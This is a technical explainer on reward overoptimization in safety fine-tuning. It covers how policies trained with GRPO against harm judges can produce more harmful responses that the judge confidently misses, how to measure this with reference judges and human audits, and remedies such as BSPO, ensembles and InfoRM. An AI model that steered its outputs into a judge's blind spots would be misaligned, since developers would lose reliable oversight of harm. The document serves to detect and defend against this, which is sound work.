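|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1,000 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 1.5% |
| Late in training | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 0.5% |

Confident misses fell from 15 to 5, while the rest of the harmful responses fell faster, from 85 to 15. As a result, the share of harmful responses that were confident misses rose from 15% to 25%. Lee and colleagues call this pattern concentration. Someone who saw only the share might mistakenly conclude that the policy was learning to exploit the judge.

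They use "escape" to mean a rise in the amount of missed harm. If 18 of the 20 late harmful responses had been confident misses, that amount would have risen from 1.5% to 1.8%, even though total harm fell by 80%. The overall harm rate would not have shown this rise either.

The two measures are linked by a simple identity:

amount of missed harm = harm rate × share of missed harm

In the example, the harm rate falls fivefold and the share of harm that the judge confidently misses rises by a factor of 1.7, so the amount of confidently missed harm falls to a third. The amount shows whether the policy is producing more harm that the judge misses. If the share is 25%, a quarter of the current harm would remain even if training removed all the rest, so the share indicates how much further the judge can help.

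### How Lee and colleagues ran the experiment

The policies were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both small by current standards. Lee and colleagues trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each of the 300 steps used 32 prompts with eight responses each, or 76,800 responses in a full run. The researchers compared six rewards:

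| Reward | Score for a response to a harmful prompt |
|---|---|
| Probability | 1 minus Jev's probability of harm |
| Probability with helpfulness | The same, with a helpfulness score added on other prompts |
| Yes/no | 1 if Jev's probability of harm is below 50%, otherwise 0 |
| Delegation | Jev's probability when confident, otherwise GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdict |
| LLM verdict | GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdict on every response |
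| WildGuard | 1 minus WildGuard's probability of harm |

Every reward penalized refusals on borderline and ordinary prompts. Each reward was tested with two training seeds per policy, but the yes/no and WildGuard rewards were tested only on Llama. Three extra Llama runs used the probability reward with weaker or stronger optimization pressure.

Two reference judges measured harm without affecting the reward. The main one was Qwen3Guard, and only its "Unsafe" label counted as harmful, not the milder "Controversial". The other was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. For each run, the researchers compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 and calculated confidence intervals by resampling prompts.

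Comparing two windows can show whether missed harm rose or fell, but it cannot locate a turning point. If missed harm reached its lowest level at step 120 and then rose slowly, the comparison could still show a fall. Optimization pressure was substantial by the end of the main runs, with a median KL divergence of 0.27 to 0.40 nats per token, or very roughly 27 to 40 nats for a 100-token response. The two gentlest runs ended at 0.06 nats per token.

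### What happened to missed harm

Across the 11 runs that used the probability reward, with or without the helpfulness score, the amount of missed harm fell in all 11 with Qwen3Guard as the reference and in 10 with gpt-oss. Seven of the declines under Qwen3Guard were statistically significant. The share rose in 37 of 44 comparisons (11 runs, each under four ways of using the two references). Most of these runs therefore show concentration.

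The next table gives results for three of the rewards on Llama. Qwen3Guard is the reference for every column except the last.

| Reward and seed | Harm rate | Share of missed harm | Amount of missed harm | Amount by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, seed 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Probability, seed 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
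| Yes/no, seed 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| Yes/no, seed 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
| WildGuard, seed 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| WildGuard, seed 2 | 10.1% → 0.6% | 1.5% → 33.0% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

Reducing the same judge's output to a yes/no reward reversed the result. Missed harm rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, which meets the criterion for escape. Total harm still fell. The success rate of HarmBench's harmful requests also fell, from 28.7% before training to 16.3% and 16.7%, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have accepted the reward.

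The two rewards that used GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdicts also raised missed harm on Llama and slightly lowered it on Qwen, but none of these changes was significant. Nobody tested the yes/no version of Jev on Qwen, so the escape may be specific to Llama.

When WildGuard was the reward, the two references disagreed about whether it missed more harm as training went on. Qwen3Guard found almost no harm by the end and no clear change in the amount WildGuard missed. By gpt-oss's labels, that amount rose in both runs, significantly in one. Of 310 late responses of the kind behind this rise, Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 Unsafe. The automatic grader for StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, also gave both policies worse scores than the starting model, which supports the gpt-oss result. No person checked the responses from these runs, so the disagreement is unresolved. A plausible explanation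 is that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are both guard classifiers and share blind spots, which is a good reason to use two references of different kinds.

Large swings within runs also make it harder to compare rewards. In one run with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, the HarmBench success rate was 73.0% at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300. Lee and colleagues' intervals do not include variation between seeds, and two seeds are too few to estimate it. The fall in missed harm under the probability reward, which appeared in 11 runs on two models, is therefore better supported than the rise under the yes/no reward.

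The helpfulness score did not undo the safety gains. With it, HarmBench success on Llama fell to 1.7% and 3.3%, and another model preferred the trained policy's ordinary answers over those of the starting model 59.4% and 53.2% of the time. On Qwen, these win rates were 44.1% and 46.5%, still below parity with the starting model but far above the 16.8% and 19.7% without the helpfulness score.

### Why a yes/no reward may let missed harm grow

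GRPO turns each reward r into an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the response:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If all eight responses to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability that a group of G responses contains both safe and unsafe ones, when each response is safe with probability s:

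P(mixed) = 1 − s^G − (1 − s)^G

When 90% of responses are safe, about 57% of groups of eight contain both safe and unsafe responses, but only about 8% do when 99% are safe. A group whose responses all get the same reward gives the policy no guidance, so a yes/no reward provides less guidance as the policy improves. The same problem arises when every response in a group is unsafe. Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models with yes/no safety rewards, and in one experiment half the groups contained only unsafe responses.

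In Lee and colleagues' Llama runs, 92% of groups on harmful prompts had identical rewards under the yes/no reward, compared with 70–75% under the probability reward. Rewards varied more within the remaining yes/no groups, with a standard deviation of 0.41 instead of 0.06. Lee and colleagues describe the resulting signal as oversized, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the wider spread does not by itself make the updates larger.

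A lack of signal would explain slow progress but not a rise in missed harm. A more likely cause, which the study did not test, is that a yes/no reward gives a confident miss the same score as a refusal. Here are the advantages for two invented groups, in which Jev's probability of harm is 0.001 for a refusal, 0.05 for a confident miss and 0.9 for a harmful response that it catches:

| Group of eight | Response | Advantage, yes/no reward | Advantage, probability reward |
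|---|---|---|---|
| 7 refusals, 1 miss | Refusal | 0 | +0.38 |
| | Miss | 0 | −2.65 |
| 6 refusals, 1 miss, 1 caught | Refusal | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| | Miss | +0.38 | +0.24 |
| | Caught | −2.65 | −2.64 |

In the first group, the probability reward strongly discourages the miss, although Jev rates it only slightly more suspicious than a refusal. The yes/no reward neither discourages nor reinforces it. In the second group, the yes/no reward reinforces the miss exactly as much as the refusals, and the probability reward reinforces it less than the refusals.

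This advantage disappears if the judge gives the harmful responses it misses the same probability of harm as safe responses, and it reverses if it gives them a lower one. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, argue that safety classifiers' probabilities often crowd near 0 and 1, which makes them poor rewards. Such a probability would behave much like a yes/no verdict. The share of groups with identical rewards is easy to log in any training run, and a high share is a warning sign.

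A probability reward can also fail badly on mathematics problems. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies against judges that saw a solution but not the correct answer. The reward was a calibrated probability that the solution was correct. With one judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller policy's answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, policies tended to exploit more accurate judges less. Harm may be an easier case because a policy can nearly always lower its harm score without exploiting the judge by refusing to answer, an option with no equivalent in mathematics.

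### What human raters found

Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward and gentler training settings. They used a stratified sample, and here "flags" includes Qwen3Guard's Controversial label:

| Group | Responses labeled | Harmful by the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev confidently passes, Qwen3Guard passes | 98 | 0.1%, after reweighting |
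| Jev confidently passes, Qwen3Guard flags | 60 | 13.3% |
| Jev uncertain | 40 | 22.5% |

Jev confidently flagged the other two responses. Of the 60 responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, eight (13.3%) were harmful. Of the 18 that Qwen3Guard labeled Unsafe, two were harmful. The seven- to ninefold overstatement by the reference judges, mentioned earlier, comes from these two rates. The 95% interval for the 13.3% rate runs from 5.0% to 23.3%, so the overstatement could be roughly four- to twentyfold.

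Correcting for this would reduce missed harm late in the two audited runs from about 1.0–1.1% to about 0.1% of responses to harmful prompts. But people also found two harmful responses among the 83 substantive answers that both judges rated safe. Including refusals, the responses both judges rated safe make up most of the policy's responses, so their 0.1% harm rate represents about as much missed harm as Qwen3Guard correctly identified. Each estimate rests on two responses, but they show that a reference judge can overcount missed harm in one group of responses and overlook real harm in another.

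If Qwen3Guard's labels overstated missed harm by a constant factor, the overstatement would not affect the direction of the trend. The audit covers only late steps, so it cannot show whether the factor stayed constant. In one audited run, missed harm as labeled by Qwen3Guard fell from 1.69% to 1.04%. If people would have confirmed 5% of those labels early in training and 20% late, real missed harm would have risen from 0.08% to 0.21%. No evidence shows that this happened, but ruling it out would require human labels from the early steps. The yes/no runs had no human audit. If people confirmed one label in nine there too, the rise of 1.5 points would be a real rise of about 0.17 points.

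The two raters also disagreed a great deal (Cohen's kappa was 0.21). When their labels differed, one designated rater's label was final. If a response counts as harmful when either rater labeled it so, a third of the 60 responses were harmful, and the references overstated missed harm only threefold. No confident miss was labeled harmful by both raters, so much of Jev's apparent blind spot may be borderline cases.

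Stronger judges did little better on the 10 confident misses in the audit. GPT-4o-mini caught none, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one. With only 10 cases, a judge that catches one could have a true catch rate as high as about 45%. Each of these responses also had at least one rater who did not call it harmful, so a judge that passed them was not clearly wrong. Still, the result agrees with evidence from outside safety. According to Lee and colleagues, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that fast LLM judges repeated more than 85% of the most confident errors of judges like Jev.

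Among the uncertain responses, which a delegate would see, GPT-4o-mini flagged seven of the nine harmful ones but also 58.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged eight of the harmful ones and 25.8% of the harmless ones. Using GPT-4o-mini as the delegate during training raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless OR-Bench-Hard requests from 25.6% to 49.7% in one comparison and from 15.7% to 39.3% in the other, with no clear gain in safety. Lee and colleagues recommend using LLM judges for monitoring but not in the reward.

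### A four-stage protocol

From these results, Lee and colleagues drew up a protocol for any judge that returns a probability:

1. **Before training**, fix the wording of the judge's questions. On labeled responses, choose the lowest confidence threshold at which confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate, then freeze it.
2. **Offline**, run the judge on human-labeled responses and count confident misses and false alarms separately. Check how many of the misses other judges share.
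3. **During training**, measure the share and amount of missed harm with two reference judges. The reward passes if the confidence interval for the change in the amount lies entirely below zero. If it lies entirely above zero, choose another judge or another form of reward. If it includes zero, or if the second reference shows a significant rise, go to the last stage.
4. **Human audit.** Have people label late responses, and check whether the delegate catches the confident misses.

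The researchers fixed only the threshold rule in advance and wrote the other criteria after seeing the results, so the study illustrates the protocol but does not independently test it. The third stage checks only the direction of change, so a reward that reduced missed harm from 10% to 8% would pass. A developer should also set a maximum acceptable amount of missed harm, and include early responses in the human audit so that people's labels can confirm the trend.

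### When the judge changes

A commercial judge can change whenever its vendor releases a new version. Lee and colleagues recommend responding to an update by repeating the offline stage, checking that the frozen threshold still meets the 95% rule, and repeating the third stage on runs that train with the new version. Switching to a different judge requires all four stages.

Jev's vendor released a new version during the study, and rescoring all 4,324 offline items cost $0.14. The two versions agreed on 98.2–99.3% of verdicts, depending on the dataset, and the number of confident misses went from 30 to 29. When misses are rare, two versions can agree on nearly all verdicts and still miss different responses. If they disagree on 1% of 1,609 responses, 16 verdicts change, which is more than half the number of confident misses. A developer should compare which responses each version misses as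 well as how many.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama with the old version of the judge and Qwen with the new one. Missed harm fell for both under the probability reward, but any difference between the two models' results could come from the policy or from the judge.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways in which a new version can differ, each with its own remedy:

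- **All scores shift but keep their order.** Recalibrating the scores is enough.
- **Some responses change places.** No conversion formula can recover the new order from the old scores, so the developer has to rescore the old responses.
- **The judge stops distinguishing between responses.** The developer should not use the new version.

Zhang and Yang had judges score proposals for machine learning research. After one judge, Mistral Small, was updated from version 3.1 to 3.2, it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different explanation for each. If a safety judge this uniform were used as the reward in GRPO, more than half of all groups of eight would have identical scores, assuming the scores were independent. They propose an audit of about 200 calls on a fixed set of items of known quality. It checks first whether the judge still gives different scores to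 items of different quality, then whether the order of the items has changed, and finally whether the scores have shifted. The average score alone would not tell these problems apart.

If the judge's version changes during a run, a new trend could come from either the policy or the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this problem by deliberately changing a judge, either substituting a smaller model or making its scoring instructions stricter. A developer can separate the two causes by rescoring saved responses from earlier checkpoints with the new version. Because the responses are the same, any shift in their scores beyond the judge's usual random variation must come from the judge. The reference judges need the same check, since an update to either could create or hide a rise in missed harm.

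## Finding the cause of a gap and testing a remedy

When real harm stops falling along with the proxy cost, a developer can average several cost models, collect more labels, change the penalty or retrain the proxy. Which remedy helps depends on the cause of the gap. Random noise, rare extreme errors and unfamiliar responses leave different signs, and a developer can look for most of these signs in responses already scored.

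### Random noise

Suppose, as in Gao and colleagues' calculation, that the proxy score is the sum of the true score and independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then adds, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true score, because a response with a very high proxy score usually has both an above-average true score and above-average noise.

If the true score and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the fraction is one half. Best-of-64 then raises the average proxy score by 3.3 points and the average true score by 1.7. Best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.6 and 2.3. Half of the proxy gain is real in both cases, but the shortfall grows from 1.7 to 2.3 points, which could be mistaken for growing exploitation of the proxy.

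The fraction also equals the squared correlation between proxy and gold scores, so a developer can estimate it on reference-policy responses even if the two models use different scales. If the gain in gold score at higher n is clearly smaller than this fraction predicts, noise alone does not explain the gap.

Another check is to train several proxies with different random seeds and average their scores. If their noise is independent, averaging five proxies divides the noise variance by five and raises the squared correlation in this example from 0.50 to 0.83. If the correlation hardly changes, the proxies share their errors, perhaps because they learned from the same mistaken labels.

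Best-of-n chooses responses by cost alone, so it doesn't change the share of harmful responses among those with the same prompt and cost. If the calibration map is right for each prompt, it already accounts for noise, and noise creates no gap between the two harm rates. A gap under best-of-n therefore suggests that the map is wrong for some prompts or at very low costs, where there are few labeled responses.

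### Rare, extreme errors

The outcome can be much worse if the noise is heavy-tailed in the strict sense that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a KL penalty does not guarantee any real improvement in this case. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed under the reference policy but true value is not, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. As that divergence approaches zero, their average true value approaches the reference policy's.

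Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but occasionally gives a response with an enormous proxy reward. For a cost model, these would be responses with enormously negative costs. Suppose the reference policy produces a cost below −t with probability 1/t³:

| Cost below | Reference probability | New probability | Fall in average cost | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | At least 10 points | 0.15 nats |
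| −100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | At least 10 points | 0.0024 nats |

More extreme errors make the same fall in average cost cheaper. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, both rows would need about 10 nats.

A harm rate always lies between 0 and 1, so it meets the theorem's condition on true value. A divergence of 0.0024 nats can change the rate by at most about 3.5 percentage points, however far the average cost falls.

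The theorem proves that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. The researchers also examined the highest scores from two reward models, with about 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found none above 100, which is consistent with light tails. Heavy-tailed error is a possible cause to rule out, but nobody has shown that it is common in cost models.

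If a few responses with extremely low harm scores are causing the gap, the average score should fall sharply at low KL while the median barely moves, and removing the 1% of responses with the lowest scores should erase most of the apparent improvement. The developer can also rerun training with a bounded reward, such as 1 minus the calibrated probability of harm, so that no single response can dominate the average. If the gap remains, it has another cause.

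### Unfamiliar responses

As noted earlier, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* compares responses with and without unexpected tokens. This comparison can show whether a policy has begun to produce responses unlike those its proxy learned from.

The researchers kept the language model's next-token output and added a second output for the score. They trained this network on the preference data with the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus 0.01 times the loss for predicting the responses' tokens. A response counts as familiar if the network gives every token in it a probability above 0.0001.

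They then trained a policy against the proxy and collected its responses. They paired each response with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. The table gives the rate of agreement in the run described earlier and in two more with different random seeds:

| Run | Familiar responses | Unfamiliar responses |
|---|---|---|
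| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

Chance would give 50%, so the proxy lost most of its ability to rank responses in the first run and about half or more in the others. These were general preferences rather than harm labels.

Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference. A longer response is more likely to contain an unexpected token, and responses grew much longer during ordinary training in these experiments. Unfamiliar responses also became more common as training went on, so they may differ from familiar ones in other ways. A fairer comparison would match responses by length and training step.

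A developer can repeat the test for a cost model as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model to predict the responses in the cost model's training data, both harmful and harmless.
2. Choose a token threshold on held-out responses from the same data, so that it marks only about 5% of them as unfamiliar.
3. At each checkpoint, sort the policy's responses into familiar and unfamiliar ones, and set aside stock refusals. These are familiar and easy to judge, so they would make the proxy look more accurate on familiar responses than it is.
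4. Within each group, compare the proxy with human labels or the gold measure. Report the share of responses that are harmful but have a cost of zero or less, matching the groups by length.

Suppose the proxy misses harm in 1% of familiar responses and 8% of unfamiliar ones throughout training. If the unfamiliar share grows from 5% to 30%, total missed harm rises from 1.35% to 3.1% of responses. The whole rise comes from the policy producing more unfamiliar responses, because the proxy's miss rate within each group hasn't changed. If missed harm is instead equally common in both groups, the likelier causes are mistaken labels or two different definitions of harm.

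### Comparing a remedy with no remedy

A remedy can lower the final harm rate just by stopping the policy earlier. The invented gold harm rates below show how to tell this from a real improvement.

| KL (nats) | No remedy | Stronger KL penalty | Better proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 24% | 24% | 22% |
| 9 | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| 16 | 12% | 12%, run ends | 8% |
| 25 | 13% | – | 7% |
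| 36 | 17% | – | 7.5% |

The stronger penalty lowers the final harm rate to 12%, five points below the rate with no remedy, but the developer could have reached the same 12% without it by keeping the checkpoint at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern for the KL penalty. The better proxy moves the turning point and also lowers the best harm rate from 12% to 7%.

It is safer to compare methods by their best gold value, since two methods can change the policy in different ways at the same KL. Each method should have the same number of tuning runs. The checkpoints compared should also have similar refusal rates on harmless prompts, because otherwise a remedy could score better by making the policy refuse more.

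Of the remedies below, only information-bottleneck reward models have been evaluated on harm data throughout a policy's training. The evidence for the others comes mainly from general instruction-following and summarization tasks.

### Keeping the policy among familiar responses

Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) uses the token test during training. Reinforcement learning estimates a value for each partial response, which is the expected reward for the finished response. If the last token is unfamiliar, BSPO replaces this value with a very low one (−15 in the main experiments). The policy therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar tokens, while the training target for familiar ones is unchanged. In theory, each update improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only familiar tokens.

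In experiments with proxies of three sizes, the gold score rose throughout training with BSPO and reached a higher value than with any alternative. With most of the alternatives, which included KL penalties and ensembles, the gold score eventually fell. It also kept rising with BSPO at KL divergences where it had already started to fall in runs with a KL penalty, so BSPO did more than stop the policy early.

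The researchers also trained a proxy on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often it preferred the trained policy to the starting one:

| Method | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO's final lead is large. The decline under ordinary training is weaker evidence because reliably detecting a four-point drop takes about 2,400 independent comparisons per checkpoint.

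BSPO may help less with harm because a cost model's training data deliberately includes harmful responses, so dangerous instructions can consist entirely of familiar tokens. If the cost model scores them incorrectly, BSPO does not discourage them. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not correct a reward model that learned the wrong preferences. Token thresholds from 0.0001 down to 0.000001 worked well, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement.

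### Ensembles

Coste and colleagues combined the scores of their five proxies, which differ only in random seed, in three ways. Translated to costs, suppose five models give one response costs of −3.5, −3, −3, −2.5 and +2:

- **The mean** is −2, so the response passes.
- **The worst case** is the highest cost, +2, so the response fails.
- **Uncertainty weighting** adds a multiple of the variance to the mean. The variance here is 4.1, so a weight of 0.5 gives −2 + 2.05 = +0.05, and the response narrowly fails.

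In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues saw no decline in the gold score up to n = 12,500 when they selected responses by an ensemble's worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score. The gold score did decline when they used the ensemble's mean score and 25% of the training labels were wrong. With proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score above the average for single proxies by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

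The decline was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where both conservative methods only reduced it unless the researchers added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single proxy, preventing the decline required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Using the ensemble with a small penalty therefore gave a better result than the penalty alone.

The main weakness of ensembles is that their members can share errors. Five models with the same base model and the same labels may all rate the same harmful response as safe, and then any combination of them will too. This may be why ensembles of four proxies still declined in most of the BSPO experiments.

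A worst-case ensemble of harm models also risks more false alarms. If each of five models wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and their errors are independent, about 23% of harmless responses will get a flag from at least one model. Correlated errors would lower this figure. A developer who tries an ensemble should track refusals of harmless prompts from the start.

### Information-bottleneck reward models

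Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to make a reward model ignore features that have nothing to do with human preferences. Their network first compresses each response into a short random code, such as 128 numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the response. It then computes the reward from the code alone. Training minimizes:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + β · (sum of both codes' KL divergences from a standard normal)

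The second term penalizes the information the code carries about the response, so the network should keep only what helps predict the annotators' choices. A larger β compresses the code more.

A bottleneck can discard irrelevant details, but it cannot detect that a feature is misleading if the feature predicts the labels well, so the opening warning in the earlier example could survive the compression. The compression may still help in practice. Policies trained with InfoRM gave much shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model, which suggests that InfoRM relied less on length.

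In the artificial-gold experiment, the gold score kept rising for the policy trained against InfoRM, but rose and then fell for the one trained against an ordinary proxy. This happened both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. The experiment used general preference data, with 1.4 billion parameters in the policy and in each proxy and seven billion in the gold model.

The harm results are less clear. InfoRM, the hacking-resistant reward model in the 2025 study by Miao and colleagues, had large wins there over an ordinary reward model used without a KL penalty, but a developer would normally include that penalty. The table compares InfoRM with an ordinary reward model used with a KL penalty, on Anthropic's red-team prompts. Each cell gives InfoRM's percentages of wins and losses as judged by GPT-4, and the rest were ties.

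| Policy | InfoRM alone | InfoRM with latent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9 – 28.4 | 42.8 – 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6 – 32.9 | 45.2 – 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 – 37.8 | 33.9 – 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1 – 27.3 | 42.1 – 18.8 |

InfoRM alone won more often than it lost on two policies and lost more often on the other two, although the paper describes its advantage as consistent. Its win rate against the starting policy also fell late in training on the red-team prompts, but not on the helpfulness prompts. The bottleneck therefore delayed the decline on harm-related prompts but did not prevent it.

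The latent penalty improved both results. It subtracts from the reward a multiple of the distance between a response's code and the typical codes of the starting policy's responses:

distance = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the response's code, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's codes. In one dimension, this would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. Under this penalty, the policy can change its wording freely as long as the codes stay similar.

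These win rates come from GPT-4 comparisons that used a prompt designed for general quality, so a policy could win on a red-team prompt by being clearer or more helpful without being safer. A direct test would measure each policy's gold harm rate at several checkpoints.

Miao and colleagues (2024) report that training on a lot of harmful data led policies to refuse harmless requests, and that the bottleneck significantly reduced these refusals. They illustrate the reduction only with individual responses, so its size is unknown. Comparing refusal rates on a set of harmless prompts, with and without the bottleneck, would measure it.

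The codes can also provide a warning during training. Miao and colleagues count a response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses would have a distance at least as large, so an unchanged policy should produce about 1% outliers. In their experiments, the share of outliers rose sharply when GPT-4 began to find overoptimized responses, based on signs such as excessive caution and repetition. The earlier paper proposes a similar distance measure and stops training when the measure's latest change is more than 10 times the average of its previous changes.

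An outlier is only evidence that the policy has changed. A policy that correctly learns to refuse bomb-making requests may also produce codes unlike those of a starting policy that complied. A developer can use a sudden rise in outliers to decide when to collect gold labels, but the rise does not show that harm has increased.

### Pessimistic reward models

Another approach is to look for overrated responses before training the policy. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, take a trained reward model and repeatedly draw several responses to a prompt, keep the one it scores highest, and train it to score that response lower. The loss is:

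average score of best-of-n − average score of a reference policy + β · preference loss

The preference loss stops the model from lowering scores that the human comparisons clearly support. Responses that score well without that support lose their advantage.

On a summarization dataset, this raised the win rate of best-of-n against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. The researchers also trained a policy against the pessimistic model without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the training data but still performed about as well as or better than policies from several established methods, so high KL alone is not a sign of overoptimization. The theoretical guarantee covers only policies whose responses the preference data represents well.

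The two win rates show a better result at only one level of pressure, so a developer would need the gold score at several values of n to know whether the turning point had moved. None of this used harm data, where the method could raise the cost of refusals, because the response that a cost model rates safest is often a refusal. Clear safety labels on refusals in the training data should limit the effect, but the developer should check that the cost model still gives refusals negative costs after training.

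### Retraining the proxy on fresh responses

If the gap comes from unfamiliar responses, the most direct remedy is to label some of them and retrain the proxy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this cycle four times. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a seven-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs of answers. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

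The gold score generally improved from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Retraining raised the best gold score and reduced the later decline, but some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every setting.

Training each proxy on the pooled data from all rounds worked much better than training it on only the latest data or on a fixed-size sample from every round. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, since the pool had four times as much by the last round. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was reliable, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

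These experiments used general preferences. The best evidence on harm is still the three rounds of *Safe RLHF*, but they have no gold curves, so we can't tell whether retraining moved the turning point.

A developer can test this by training two new proxies, each with 5,000 extra labels. The first gets labels on the latest policy's responses, and the second gets labels on the reference policy's. If only the first moves the turning point, familiarity matters, but if both move it equally, the proxy just needed more data. The sample from the latest policy should include many responses that the old proxy passed as safe, since labeling only flagged responses wouldn't correct the cases where it missed harm. All the labels also need to use the same definition of harm, or pooling them will add noise.

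### From symptom to next measurement

Several causes can act at once, so fixing one may narrow the gap without closing it. The developer should start with the checks that need no new labels, such as comparing the mean and median harm scores or rescoring saved responses.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Gold gains are a steady fraction of proxy gains, with no turn | Random noise in the proxy | Average five proxies and see whether their correlation with gold rises |
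| Average proxy cost falls sharply at low KL, but the median hardly moves | Rare, extreme errors | Remove the lowest 1% of costs, then rerun with a bounded reward |
| Missed harm is concentrated in unfamiliar responses, and their share is growing | The policy has left the proxy's training data | Retrain with labels on fresh responses, and compare with equally many labels on reference responses |
| Missed harm is equally common in familiar and unfamiliar responses | Mistaken labels or different definitions of harm | Have people relabel a sample under one written definition |
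| Proxies with different seeds pass the same harmful responses | Shared labels or a shared base model | Train a proxy with a different base model, then one with new labels |
| Harm is low, but refusals of harmless requests are rising | The training objective rewards refusal | Train directly against the gold model and see whether refusals still rise |
| Harm and proxy cost rise together in a constrained run | A weaker constraint, not a failing proxy | Compare checkpoints with similar proxy costs and check the multiplier λ |
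| Two gold measures disagree about the trend | At least one gold measure is unreliable | Collect human labels on both early and late responses |
| The gap changes suddenly when a judge is updated | A new judge version | Rescore saved responses with the old and new versions |
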